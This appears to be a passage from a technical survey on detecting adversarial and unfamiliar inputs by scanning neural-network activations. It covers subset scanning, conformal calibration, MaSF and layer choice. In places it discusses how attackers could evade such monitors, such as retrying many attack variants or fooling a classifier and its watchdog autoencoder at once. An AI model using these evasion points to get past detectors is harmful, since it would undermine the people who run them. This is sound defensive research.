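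Suppose an anomaly pushes 1% of the 96,800 nodes to the lowest possible p-value, which is 1/9,001 with a background set of 9,000. With no limit on α, the expected score rises about 2%, from 35,600 to 36,200. With αmax = 0.05, a clean input has about 4,840 p-values at or below the limit, for a score of 4,840 × ln(20), or about 14,500. The anomaly raises the count to about 5,760 and the score to about 17,250, an increase of 19%.

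A low αmax doesn't suit every anomaly, though. The table adds a weak, widespread anomaly, in which 10% of the nodes have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The figures in brackets show how many standard deviations of the clean scores each score is above the clean average, assuming the nodes are independent.

| αmax | Clean input | Strong anomaly, 1% of nodes | Weak anomaly, 10% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
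| No limit | 35,600 | 36,200 (4) | 43,700 (54) |
| 0.05 | 14,500 | 17,250 (14) | 20,300 (29) |
| 0.001 | 670 | 8,900 (120) | 940 (4) |

An αmax of 0.05 is a reasonable compromise for a builder who doesn't know what to expect. The builder can also run two scans, one with a low αmax and one with no limit, and divide the tolerable false alarms between them. αmax must also be well above 1/(M + 1), the smallest p-value possible with M background inputs. With 200 background inputs, that minimum is about 0.005, so a scan with αmax = 0.001 would give every input a score of zero.

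Real nodes are correlated, so clean scores vary much more than this model predicts. With αmax = 0.05 and independent nodes, the clean scores have a standard deviation of about 200. If low p-values at different nodes have an average correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 6,300. The strong anomaly's increase of 2,750 is then less than half a standard deviation, and the detector would usually miss it.

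### Correcting the score for the search

*Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* deals with the same bias in graphs, where the scan may select only connected groups of nodes. The usual Berk-Jones formula compares the share of low p-values in a group with α, but the best group out of many will have a much larger share by chance. The paper therefore replaces α with α′, the share expected in the best group of the same size when there is no anomaly. To estimate α′, the researchers made 200 copies of the graph, gave the nodes random p-values, and searched each copy.

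One example used a graph of 7,066 nodes with a planted anomaly of 100 nodes. At α = 0.01, 75% of the planted nodes had low p-values, and the group had an uncorrected Berk-Jones score of 289. But the uncorrected scan selected a group of 900 nodes at α = 0.09, which scored about 1,100 because 74.4% of its p-values were low. The best group of that size would have had 69.9% low p-values by chance, so its corrected score was only 4.5. The corrected scan instead selected a group of 202 nodes at α = 0.01, where 73.3% of p-values were low, compared with 34.7% by chance.

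| | Planted nodes found | Share of selected nodes that were planted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan | 75% | 8% |
| Corrected scan | 69% | 72% |

In tests on five graphs, the corrected scan had an average F-score of 0.603, compared with 0.451 for the best earlier method. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Without the correction, the same search did worse than nearly all the earlier methods, so the improvement came from the correction.

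The correction takes a simple form for a neural network, where the scan may select any set of nodes. By chance, a layer of J nodes should contain about J × α low p-values, and the best subset of k nodes can include all of them. The score for a single input then becomes

max over k of k × ln(k/(J × p(k))).

This formula compares the number of low p-values with the number expected in the whole layer. If the 96,800 nodes are independent, a clean input would score roughly 200, the strong anomaly 4,400 and the weak one 9,100, without any αmax. The formula looks promising, but the graph paper did not test it on neural networks.

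Even a corrected score needs a threshold, because the scan still takes the highest score over many group sizes and values of α. For graphs, the threshold comes from scoring more copies of the graph with random p-values. These p-values are independent across nodes, so the same method would greatly underestimate how much clean scores from a neural network vary.

### Ranking the score against clean inputs

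Shuffling is a common way to calibrate a scan when the distribution of scores without an anomaly is unknown. The analyst shuffles the observed values many times, scans each arrangement, and counts how often it scores higher than the original. Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, show that this works almost as well as knowing the true distribution when the anomaly is an unbroken interval in a sequence. But they point out that it makes sense only if the possible subsets have some structure. A scan over nodes can select any subset, so shuffling the p-values among the nodes always gives the same score.

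The best source of comparison scores is therefore a held-out clean set, which preserves the correlations between nodes. Calibration takes four steps:

1. Set aside n clean inputs that played no part in building the background set or choosing the layer, the scoring rule or αmax.
2. Score each of them exactly as the detector will score new inputs, and store the n scores.
3. Score the new input. If b of the held-out scores are at least as high, its final p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1).
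4. Raise an alarm if this p-value is at or below the target false positive rate.

With 200 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector raises an alarm when no more than nine held-out scores equal or exceed the new one. The builder can therefore store only the tenth-highest held-out score, which a new score must exceed to raise an alarm.

Statisticians call this final value a *conformal p-value*. The first step is there because the score must be trained independently of the calibration data, a condition given in *ConfHit* (2026), which builds on such p-values for generative design. Min and colleagues' monitor reused its calibration examples and exceeded its 10% target in most tests.

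### What the guarantee covers

If the held-out inputs and a new clean input are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the false positive rate is at most the target. This holds no matter how correlated the nodes are, and even if the p-values at individual nodes are wrong, because every clean input goes through the same calculation. It doesn't show that the detector can catch anomalies, since a detector that gave each input a random score would also meet the target.

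The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines the false positive rate for a single held-out set. If scores have no ties, the actual rate of a detector calibrated on n held-out inputs follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is the target rate times n + 1, rounded down. With 200 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, the distribution is Beta(10, 191), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. For 95% of held-out sets, the actual rate would be between about 2.4% and 8.4%.

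| Held-out inputs | Standard deviation, 5% target | Standard deviation, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The error is larger relative to the target when the target is low. With 200 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, the standard deviation is 70% of the target.

Raising the threshold makes it more certain that the false-alarm rate is within the target, but the detector will miss more anomalies. With 200 held-out clean inputs, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives only about a 55% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is 5% or less. Setting it at the sixth-highest score raises that chance to about 94% and lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3%.

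This calculation works for a threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also give a method that covers every threshold, so the builder can choose one after seeing the scores. The method increases the p-values enough to make them valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

None of this protects against a mismatch between the held-out inputs and those in use, which can push the false positive rate far above the target. Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to cases where the mix of inputs shifts, as *ConfHit* notes, but the builder then needs to know how the mix has changed.

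### MaSF: p-values for filters, layers and the whole network

Haroush and colleagues built this kind of calibration into their detector for image classifiers, MaSF, which is named after its three stages (Max-Simes-Fisher). It must also turn thousands of p-values into one reliable alarm, though it doesn't search for a subset of nodes.

MaSF takes the largest output of each filter and converts it to a two-sided p-value using training images of the predicted class. It then combines the p-values within each layer using Simes' method, and combines the resulting layer p-values using Fisher's method. This combination did best in the MaSF paper's comparison of the two methods. Giving each layer a single p-value puts large and small layers on the same scale, so a layer with many filters doesn't dominate the total.

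MaSF uses a held-out validation set only in its last stage, where it ranks the input image's Fisher statistic against those of validation images from the same class. The resulting p-value determines whether MaSF raises an alarm.

The paper's Propositions 1 and 2 are the two limits on false alarms given earlier, the first for comparing an image with every class and the second for comparing it only with the predicted class. Proposition 1 keeps the false alarm rate at or below α because the largest p-value is never smaller than the one for the image's true class, which is at or below α with probability at most α.

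Proposition 2 applies to MaSF, which checks only the predicted class. Its limit on the false positive rate is α times the share of correct predictions, plus the share of wrong ones. The proof assumes that the false positive rate is at most α when the prediction is right. This isn't quite justified, because the validation set for a class includes images that the network misclassifies. If those images had unusually low scores, correctly classified images would exceed the threshold slightly more often than α. The safe limit is α plus the share of wrong predictions. For the earlier classifier that is right 92% of the time, this is 13% instead of 12.6%, so the difference is small in practice.

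Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on 18 combinations of network, familiar dataset and unfamiliar dataset. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. ResFlow is a learned model of how likely the activations are, and GRAM checks whether products of filter outputs stay within the range seen in training.

| Detector | Average | Worst combination |
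|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence in its prediction | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| ResFlow | 89.6% | 48.9% |
| GRAM | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

The guarantee doesn't hold for these runs because, to match earlier studies, the researchers estimated every distribution from training images and set each threshold so that exactly 5% of the familiar test images exceeded it. The results therefore show how well MaSF separates familiar from unfamiliar images, but not whether it can keep to a false positive rate chosen in advance. In separate runs with held-out images, where the guarantee did hold, MaSF detected about as many unfamiliar images.

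On MobileNet-V2, a small image network, MaSF took 11.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 394 for GRAM and 12.4 for the network itself.

MaSF performed worst on similar datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday objects, and the researchers used each in turn as the unfamiliar set. A version of MaSF that gave 5% of the weight to the final layer caught an average of 17% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 28% using the network's own confidence. Increasing the weight to 25% raised MaSF's average to 23%.

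Increasing the final layer's weight further showed how coarse p-values can make a threshold useless. With half the weight on that layer, detection fell to zero for the ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-100, even when the unfamiliar images came from very different datasets. The AUROC in those tests was still between 0.86 and 0.90. Each class had only 500 training images, and the researchers explain that both familiar and unfamiliar images got the lowest possible p-value in the final layer. If more than 5% of clean inputs tie for the highest score, no threshold can flag anomalies with that score without exceeding a 5% false positive rate.

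GRAM did better than MaSF on the DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-100, and Haroush and colleagues suggest that this is because DenseNet's layers are strongly correlated. Correlation makes Fisher's statistic vary more on clean images, which raises the threshold. Grouping weakly correlated layers together to reduce this variation improved the results only slightly.

### How many alarms are real

A detector can meet its target false positive rate and still produce almost entirely false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 anomalous ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 900 of its 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

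The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate, assuming the detector still catches 90% of anomalies. The last column gives the number of held-out inputs needed to keep the standard deviation of the actual false positive rate to about a third of the target.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
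| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% | 200 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 100,000 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold can only catch the same number of anomalies or fewer. A detection rate reported at a 5% false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform at 0.1%. Haroush and colleagues similarly criticize AUROC for giving every false positive rate equal weight, although only the low ones matter in practice.

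The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks a customer's request, even 0.1% may be too high. If it sends the input to a slower, more accurate check, 5%, or 50,000 false alarms per million inputs, may be acceptable. If that check also catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of the clean inputs it receives, 24% of the inputs that both flag are anomalous, assuming their errors are independent. The true figure will probably be lower, because a clean input that one detector flags is more likely to be flagged by another.

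### Testing a stream of inputs

The target false positive rate applies to each input separately. Over 100 clean inputs, a detector with a 5% false positive rate has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the target by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 inputs to 5%, the detector would have to flag only inputs with a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which requires about 20,000 held-out inputs. The correction can't be applied to a stream with no fixed end, because it depends on knowing the number of tests.

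Most monitors benefit more from limiting the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their final p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the first k inputs. On average, at most a fraction q of the flagged inputs are clean. Bates and colleagues prove that this bound holds for conformal p-values even though every input is ranked against the same held-out scores.

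On credit card fraud data with q = 20%, a refined version of the procedure caught 68% of the frauds, and an average of 19% of its alarms were false. Using the larger p-values that are valid for 90% of held-out sets reduced these figures to 61% and 16%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the same change cut detection from 42% to 10%, so the extra certainty can mean missing many more anomalies when they are hard to separate from clean inputs.

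However, anomalies made up 10% of these test batches, and detecting rarer ones takes far more held-out inputs. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains ten anomalies, and nine of them score higher than every held-out input. The procedure can flag those nine at q = 10% only if their p-values are at most 9 × 0.10/10,000, or 0.00009, which requires about 11,000 held-out inputs. It also can't run until the whole batch is in, so it suits a daily review better than a monitor that must block a prompt before the model answers.

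Combining weak evidence from many inputs is riskier, because an unlucky held-out set pushes all their p-values in the same direction. With n held-out inputs, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates over many inputs. Bates and colleagues calculate that if there are three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, and both sets are large, Fisher's combination test will have a false positive rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

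Repeated testing also helps an attacker. If each version of an attack has a 10% chance of escaping detection, and the chances are independent, 22 versions give a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Trying all 22 would raise about 20 alarms on average, so it makes sense to count alarms per user as well as judge each input separately.

The builder can check the threshold against the overall alarm rate. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% and one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, about 5.1% of inputs should raise an alarm. If 8% of the last 10,000 did, the held-out set may have been unrepresentative by chance, the ordinary inputs may have changed, or someone may be sending many anomalous inputs. Examining a random sample of the alarms should show whether they are attacks. If most are harmless, the builder needs a larger or more recent held-out set, and possibly a new background set.

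## Choosing layers, and how well the method detects altered images and audio

A detector can scan one layer, several layers separately, or all of a network's nodes at once. This choice can matter more than any setting discussed so far. In one experiment on speech, scanning the same attacked recordings gave an AUROC of 0.98 at one layer and 0.04 at another. The first studies to compare layers, from 2018 to 2020, used networks that are very small by current standards, so their results are less useful for choosing a layer today than for seeing how much layers can differ.

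### Altered photographs

Speakman and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2018, on a simple image classifier with 96,800 nodes. They used 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the background and altered others with attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε, depending on which change would increase the classifier's error. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 is 5% of the range.

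At that strength, subset scanning had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for a score that included all the nodes. Against the weakest attacks, the scan's AUROC was close to 0.5. Weak attacks fool a classifier less often, but the ones that succeed are the hardest to detect.

### Why a layer can score below 0.5

In some layers, the altered photographs scored lower than the clean ones because activity that a clean photograph normally produces was missing. Speakman and colleagues call this effect "interference", in which unusual activations in the early layers suppress the pattern that the original image would have produced in deeper layers.

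For example, a clean photograph of a horse strongly activates the nodes that respond to horses. Few background photographs do this, so the horse photograph gets low p-values at those nodes, which raise its score. If an attack weakens the response to the horse, those p-values rise, and the altered photograph gets a lower score than the original.

Interference also makes it risky to score all the layers together. Suppose two layers have 1,000 nodes each, and a clean input produces about 50 low p-values in each layer. An attack adds 30 in the early layer and removes 30 in the deeper one, so the total is still 100. This cancellation may explain part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.82, because a subset scan can leave out the nodes whose p-values are no longer low.

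*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) also found that attacks raise some activations and lower others, and *DAAIN* (2021) found that altered inputs switch some pairs of activations off and others on. But the altered pixels could cause both effects directly, without the early activations causing the later loss.

A layer with an AUROC far below 0.5 can still be useful if the detector treats low scores as anomalous, which would turn 0.04 into 0.96. But whether low or high scores should be flagged depends on the anomaly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a detector that flags images when the classifier has low confidence in its prediction. As an attack grew stronger, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.370 to 0.105 and then 0.023, because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong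 class. Flagging high confidence instead would catch these attacks but miss unfamiliar images, which the original detector caught fairly well.

A builder who doesn't know whether anomalous inputs will score high or low should therefore treat both unusually high and unusually low scan scores as suspicious, allowing half of the tolerable false alarms at each end. This choice is separate from using two-sided p-values at the nodes.

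### Autoencoders

Cintas and colleagues scanned small autoencoders that reproduced images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used 7,000 background images for each, then tested 1,500 clean images and 1,500 altered ones. Besides FGSM, the attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The table shows the AUROC at each convolutional layer, with an ε of 0.01 for BIM.

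| Layer | Clothing, BIM | Clothing, HopSkipJump | Digits, BIM | Digits, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.859 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.282 | 0.228 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.594 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.882 |

The researchers argue that the middle of an autoencoder reduces each image to a basic representation, so an altered image looks like a normal one. This would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not 0.34 or 0.16. The AUROC can fall that low only if the altered images have lost some normal activity, as in Speakman and colleagues' classifier.

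The near-perfect results in the first layer may be due to the plain black backgrounds of the digit and clothing images, where the clean pixels are exactly 0. Noise pushes some of these pixels slightly above 0, and the activations of nodes that receive them as input can then exceed all 7,000 background activations. Anomalies were much harder to detect in photographs, which have no such blank areas. On an autoencoder for CIFAR-10, the AUROC for FGSM was only 0.755 at an ε of 0.10, whereas on clothing it was 0.974 at an ε of 0.01. On digits and clothing, a rule that counted nearly black pixels might do as well as the scan.

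Cintas and colleagues also compared the scan with Defense-GAN, a detector that learns to generate clean images and measures how far an input is from the closest image it can produce. The third column below shows results for scanning the autoencoder's reconstruction error at each pixel instead of its activations. All the attacks use FGSM.

| Images and ε | Defense-GAN | Scan of reconstruction error | Scan of activations |
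|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0.01 | 0.353 | 0.672 | 0.974 |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Digits, 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.983 | 1.0 |
| Digits, 0.25 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Photographs, 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| Photographs, 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.935 | 0.997 |

The scan of activations did at least as well in every row, and its advantage was largest for subtle attacks. But Defense-GAN's AUROC of 0.234 is suspicious. Changing pixels by 1% should hardly affect its measurement, so I would expect a value near 0.5. One possible reason is that the altered set contained only images on which the attack succeeded. A change of 1% seldom fools a digit classifier that is 99.2% accurate, so the images that did fool it may have been unusual even before they were altered. Comparing each image with its own unaltered version would have avoided this problem.

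Training the clothing autoencoder on data that already contained BIM images lowered the first layer's AUROC from 0.964 to 0.909 when 1% of the training images were altered, and to 0.823 when 9% were. The detector therefore still worked, though less well, when the background set remained clean.

### Speech recognisers

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* tested two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The attack on DeepSpeech adds faint noise to a recording so that the recogniser transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. The attack on Lingvo does the same, but places the noise at frequencies where the speech makes it hard to hear. The table gives the AUROC for each of the four layers scanned in each recogniser, in the study's order.

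| | DeepSpeech, Common Voice | DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Lingvo, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer listed | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.755 |
| Second | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Third | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.571 |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.527 | 0.479 |
| Background, clean and attacked recordings | 800, 200, 90 | 800, 200, 90 | 300, 100, 100 |

An earlier detector, which checks whether consecutive parts of a recording depend on each other in the usual way, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.930 on the two DeepSpeech tests. The scan did better, but only at its best layer. Choosing one of the four layers at random would have given an average AUROC of 0.58 on Common Voice and 0.53 on LibriSpeech.

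In the scan's favour, the third layer was the best on both collections, so someone who chose it using Common Voice would have got 0.982 on LibriSpeech. But the fourth layer fell from 0.903 to 0.527, so a good result on one collection doesn't always carry over to the other. Both tests used the same attack, so they don't show whether the same layer would suit a different one.

With 100 clean and 100 attacked recordings, the AUROC of a useless layer has a standard error of about 0.04. Lingvo's highest AUROC, 0.755, is too high to be luck, even allowing for the choice of the best of four layers, but the other three layers are hard to distinguish from chance. The recogniser and the attack both changed between the DeepSpeech and Lingvo tests, so it isn't clear which made detection harder.

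### How much these results prove

All three studies summarise detection with AUROC, so the next table gives estimates of the share of attacks caught at three false positive rates. The estimates assume that clean and attacked scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.755 (Lingvo) | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.82 (photographs, all nodes) | 36% | 15% | 4% |
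| 0.94 (photographs, subset scan) | 71% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.982 (DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech) | 91% | 74% | 45% |

Real scores can differ a lot from this model, so studies should also report detection at a fixed threshold. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) does so for medical images. In one of its tests, two detectors had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.857, but both missed 34.8% of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

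The networks were also small. The autoencoder for digits and clothing has 4,385 parameters, and the 2018 classifier has 96,800 nodes. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes a million or more activations as common in modern networks. More nodes give a scan more evidence, but also more correlated variation among clean inputs.

In the autoencoder study, Cintas and colleagues designed their attacks to fool separate classifiers, not the autoencoders they scanned, so the results don't show whether scanning an attacked classifier would work as well. They do suggest that a defender without access to a classifier's activations could run a small autoencoder alongside it and scan that instead. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could try to fool both networks at once. The audio study includes an argument that an attack designed to evade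 the scan would be very slow to compute, but no test of such an attack.

### Later tests on images and audio

Subset scanning has had mixed results since 2020. *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization* (Kim, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four networks that estimate motion between video frames. The attacks were small patches pasted onto both frames. The 2020 version of the scan had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.66, even when the patch covered 4.8% of the image.

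The researchers then restricted the search to nodes that read the same region of the image, to exclude low p-values that occurred by chance elsewhere. The AUROC for the larger patches rose to between 0.58 and 1.00, with 1.00 in three of the eight tests. For patches covering 0.5% of the image, it was between 0.52 and 0.78. However, the researchers chose a region about the size of the largest patch, so they built some knowledge of the attack into the detector.

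As in the autoencoders, early layers were best in three of the four networks, but deeper layers were best in FlowNetC, where the patch's effect spreads as the signal moves through the network.

No single depth is best for detecting unfamiliar inputs either. Rai and colleagues found that early layers worked best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain scans. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, sometimes invents sentences when there is no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the signs of these inventions grew stronger towards the deeper layers of the encoder.

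*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) found that the final layer performed best in most of the seven vision models it examined. But its detector uses the model's own final classification or projection step to measure how confidently each layer's output matches a known class. That step was trained on the final layer's output, so the comparison puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. Scanning activations directly, without that step, avoids this problem.

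### Combining layers

Using several layers usually helps. Haroush and colleagues report that combining layers improved detection by 50% on average over single-layer versions of their detector, and Raghuram and colleagues found that including more layers generally improved detection of adversarial images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers improved the paper's main detector on every dataset, although a variant of Mahalanobis distance sometimes performed worse with them.

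Summing the raw scan scores is a poor way to combine layers because these scores grow with the number of nodes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) scanned eight layers of a skin disease classifier after adding small perturbations to the images. The table compares the sum of all eight scores with the first layer's score alone.

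| Unfamiliar images | First layer | Sum of eight layers | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken under different conditions | 0.854 | 0.910 | 0.744 |
| Dermatofibroma, a disease absent from training | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.809 |
| Vascular lesions, also absent from training | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.732 |

For the two diseases, the sum was almost identical to the first layer alone, as one would expect if the first layer dominated the total. At the usual image size, the first layer of this type of network has about 800,000 nodes, while the final layer has only 7. Scanning the final layer alone, without perturbations, gave AUROCs of 0.808 and 0.708, so the sum hid useful evidence from that layer.

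The result for images taken under different conditions is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the perturbations. Without them, the first layer's AUROC was 0.416. The researchers set the strength of the perturbations using the unfamiliar images themselves, which someone building a detector for unknown anomalies would not have.

Converting each layer's score to a p-value first, as MaSF does, keeps the largest layer from dominating. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) also does this and compares five ways of merging the results. A builder can do the same with scan scores:

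1. Choose candidate layers spread across the network's depth, before looking at any anomalies.
2. Scan each layer separately.
3. Rank each layer's score against those of clean inputs, and turn the rank into a two-sided p-value, so that missing activity counts as well as excess activity.
4. Combine the layers' p-values, for example by taking the smallest or using Fisher's statistic.
5. Put a second set of held-out clean inputs through the same steps, and set the alarm threshold from their combined results.

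The last step corrects for testing several layers. If eight independent layers each had a false positive rate of 5%, 34% of clean inputs would raise an alarm in at least one layer. The Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but it is stricter than necessary when layers tend to raise alarms on the same inputs. *p-DkNN* (2022) corrects for multiple tests and then averages the p-values across layers. Doubling the average gives a valid p-value however strongly the layers depend on each other, but one very low p-value among many ordinary ones has little effect on the average.

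Whichever rule combines the layers, every uninformative layer makes detection harder, so there is a reason to narrow the list.

### Narrowing the list without the test anomalies

Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on the test anomalies exaggerates how well the detector works. If 13 layers were useless and their scores were independent, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.57 on 100 clean and 100 anomalous inputs. The larger risk is that the chosen layer works only for the attack in the test. Akumu and colleagues used the layers that earlier papers had found most discriminative for each task. This was reasonable for comparing histograms with raw activations, but their AUROCs don't indicate how well a detector would do on an unknown anomaly.

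If some examples of anomalies are available, the builder can choose layers using one kind of anomaly and test the detector on another. Layers chosen this way would pass the test in Cintas and colleagues' experiments, where the first convolutional layer and the pooling layer after it were the best, or tied for best, under all four attacks.

Layers can also be chosen using clean inputs alone. Meza De la Jara and colleagues average the scores of several layers and prefer the combination whose clean scores are most concentrated in a few bins of a histogram. They tested this on one CLIP model, which matches images with text, with 95% of familiar images accepted. The average share of unfamiliar images missed across four datasets fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but on one of the four it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The best combinations also differed between datasets.

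Rai and colleagues found this criterion unstable on small medical datasets, where changing the number of bins could reduce the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. Averaging over several bin counts helped in most of their tests, but for one model's hardest tissue-slide test, the chosen layers had an AUROC of 0.364, compared with 0.527 for the final layer alone. Even when clean scores cluster tightly, anomalies can fall inside the cluster. Without examples of anomalies, it is therefore safer to keep a few layers from different depths than to rely on the single layer that looks best on clean data.

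## Scanning a group of inputs together

Some anomalies are too faint to detect in one input but easy to detect in a hundred, because they affect the same nodes each time. McFowland and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who makes each transaction look almost legitimate, so that only a group of them looks suspicious.

Suppose a faint alteration affects 50 of a layer's 1,000 nodes, and raises the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less at each of them from 5% to 20%. One altered image then has about 58 low p-values instead of the expected 50, which is well within normal variation. But in a batch of 100 altered images, each of the 50 affected nodes has a low p-value for about 20 images instead of the expected 5, an excess of nearly seven standard deviations.

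Group scanning therefore suits audits of an existing collection, such as a dataset or a generator's outputs, but not services that must judge each prompt as it arrives.

### Why the inputs must share their affected nodes

A group scan starts from a table of p-values with one row per input and one column per node. It looks for a set of inputs and a set of nodes that together contain too many low p-values. The score covers every selected input at every selected node, so the scan can't choose different nodes for different inputs.

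For example, suppose α is fixed at 0.08 and each of three inputs has p-values of 0.08 or lower at two nodes. With the Berk-Jones statistic, one input and its two nodes score 2 × ln(1/0.08), or 5.05. If the two nodes are the same for all three inputs, the subset contains six p-values, all low, and scores 15.2.

If no two inputs have low p-values at the same node, a subset that includes every low p-value must cover three inputs and six nodes. Only 6 of its 18 p-values are low, so it scores 4.7, less than the scan would get by returning one input alone. This lower score is useful because clean inputs also have low p-values by chance, but mostly at different nodes.

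### The alternating search

A table of 800 inputs and 4,096 nodes has about 10^1,474 possible subsets. The sorting shortcut for single inputs can't search inputs and nodes at the same time, but it can find the best inputs for a fixed set of nodes, or the best nodes for a fixed set of inputs. McFowland and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Choose a set of nodes at random.
2. Sort the inputs by their share of low p-values at those nodes. Score the top one, the top two, and so on, and keep the best-scoring set.
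3. Sort the nodes by their share of low p-values among the selected inputs, and keep the best-scoring set in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.
5. Start again from other random sets of nodes, and return the highest score found.

Steps 2 and 3 also try different values of α. The following example keeps α at 0.08.

| Input | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
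|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Suppose the search starts with nodes 2 and 3. Inputs A, B and C each have one low p-value there and D has none, so the best set of inputs is A, B and C, with a score of 3.7. For those three inputs, the best nodes are 1 and 2, which raise the score to 15.2. Another round changes nothing, so the search stops.

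If the search starts with nodes 4 and 5 instead, only D has a low p-value, so the search selects D, narrows the nodes to node 4, and stops with a score of 2.5. This is a *local optimum*, meaning that changing only the inputs or only the nodes can't improve the score, although a much better subset exists. Restarting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In McFowland and colleagues' experiments, 50 restarts found a subset close to the best with high probability, and each search took fewer than three rounds on average.

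### Altered and generated images

Detection gets harder as the share of anomalous inputs in the batch falls. In the example of the faint alteration, if only half of the 100 images are altered, each affected node is about 3.4 standard deviations above its expected count. If a tenth are altered, the figure is 0.7, and raising it to 3.4 would take a batch of 2,500 images. The scan can do somewhat better by leaving out clean images, but it first has to identify them.

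*Deep Mining* reports the same relationship in practice. Speakman and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs with the basic iterative method and scanned a 20-layer image classifier. Detection power increased with the share of altered images in the test set.

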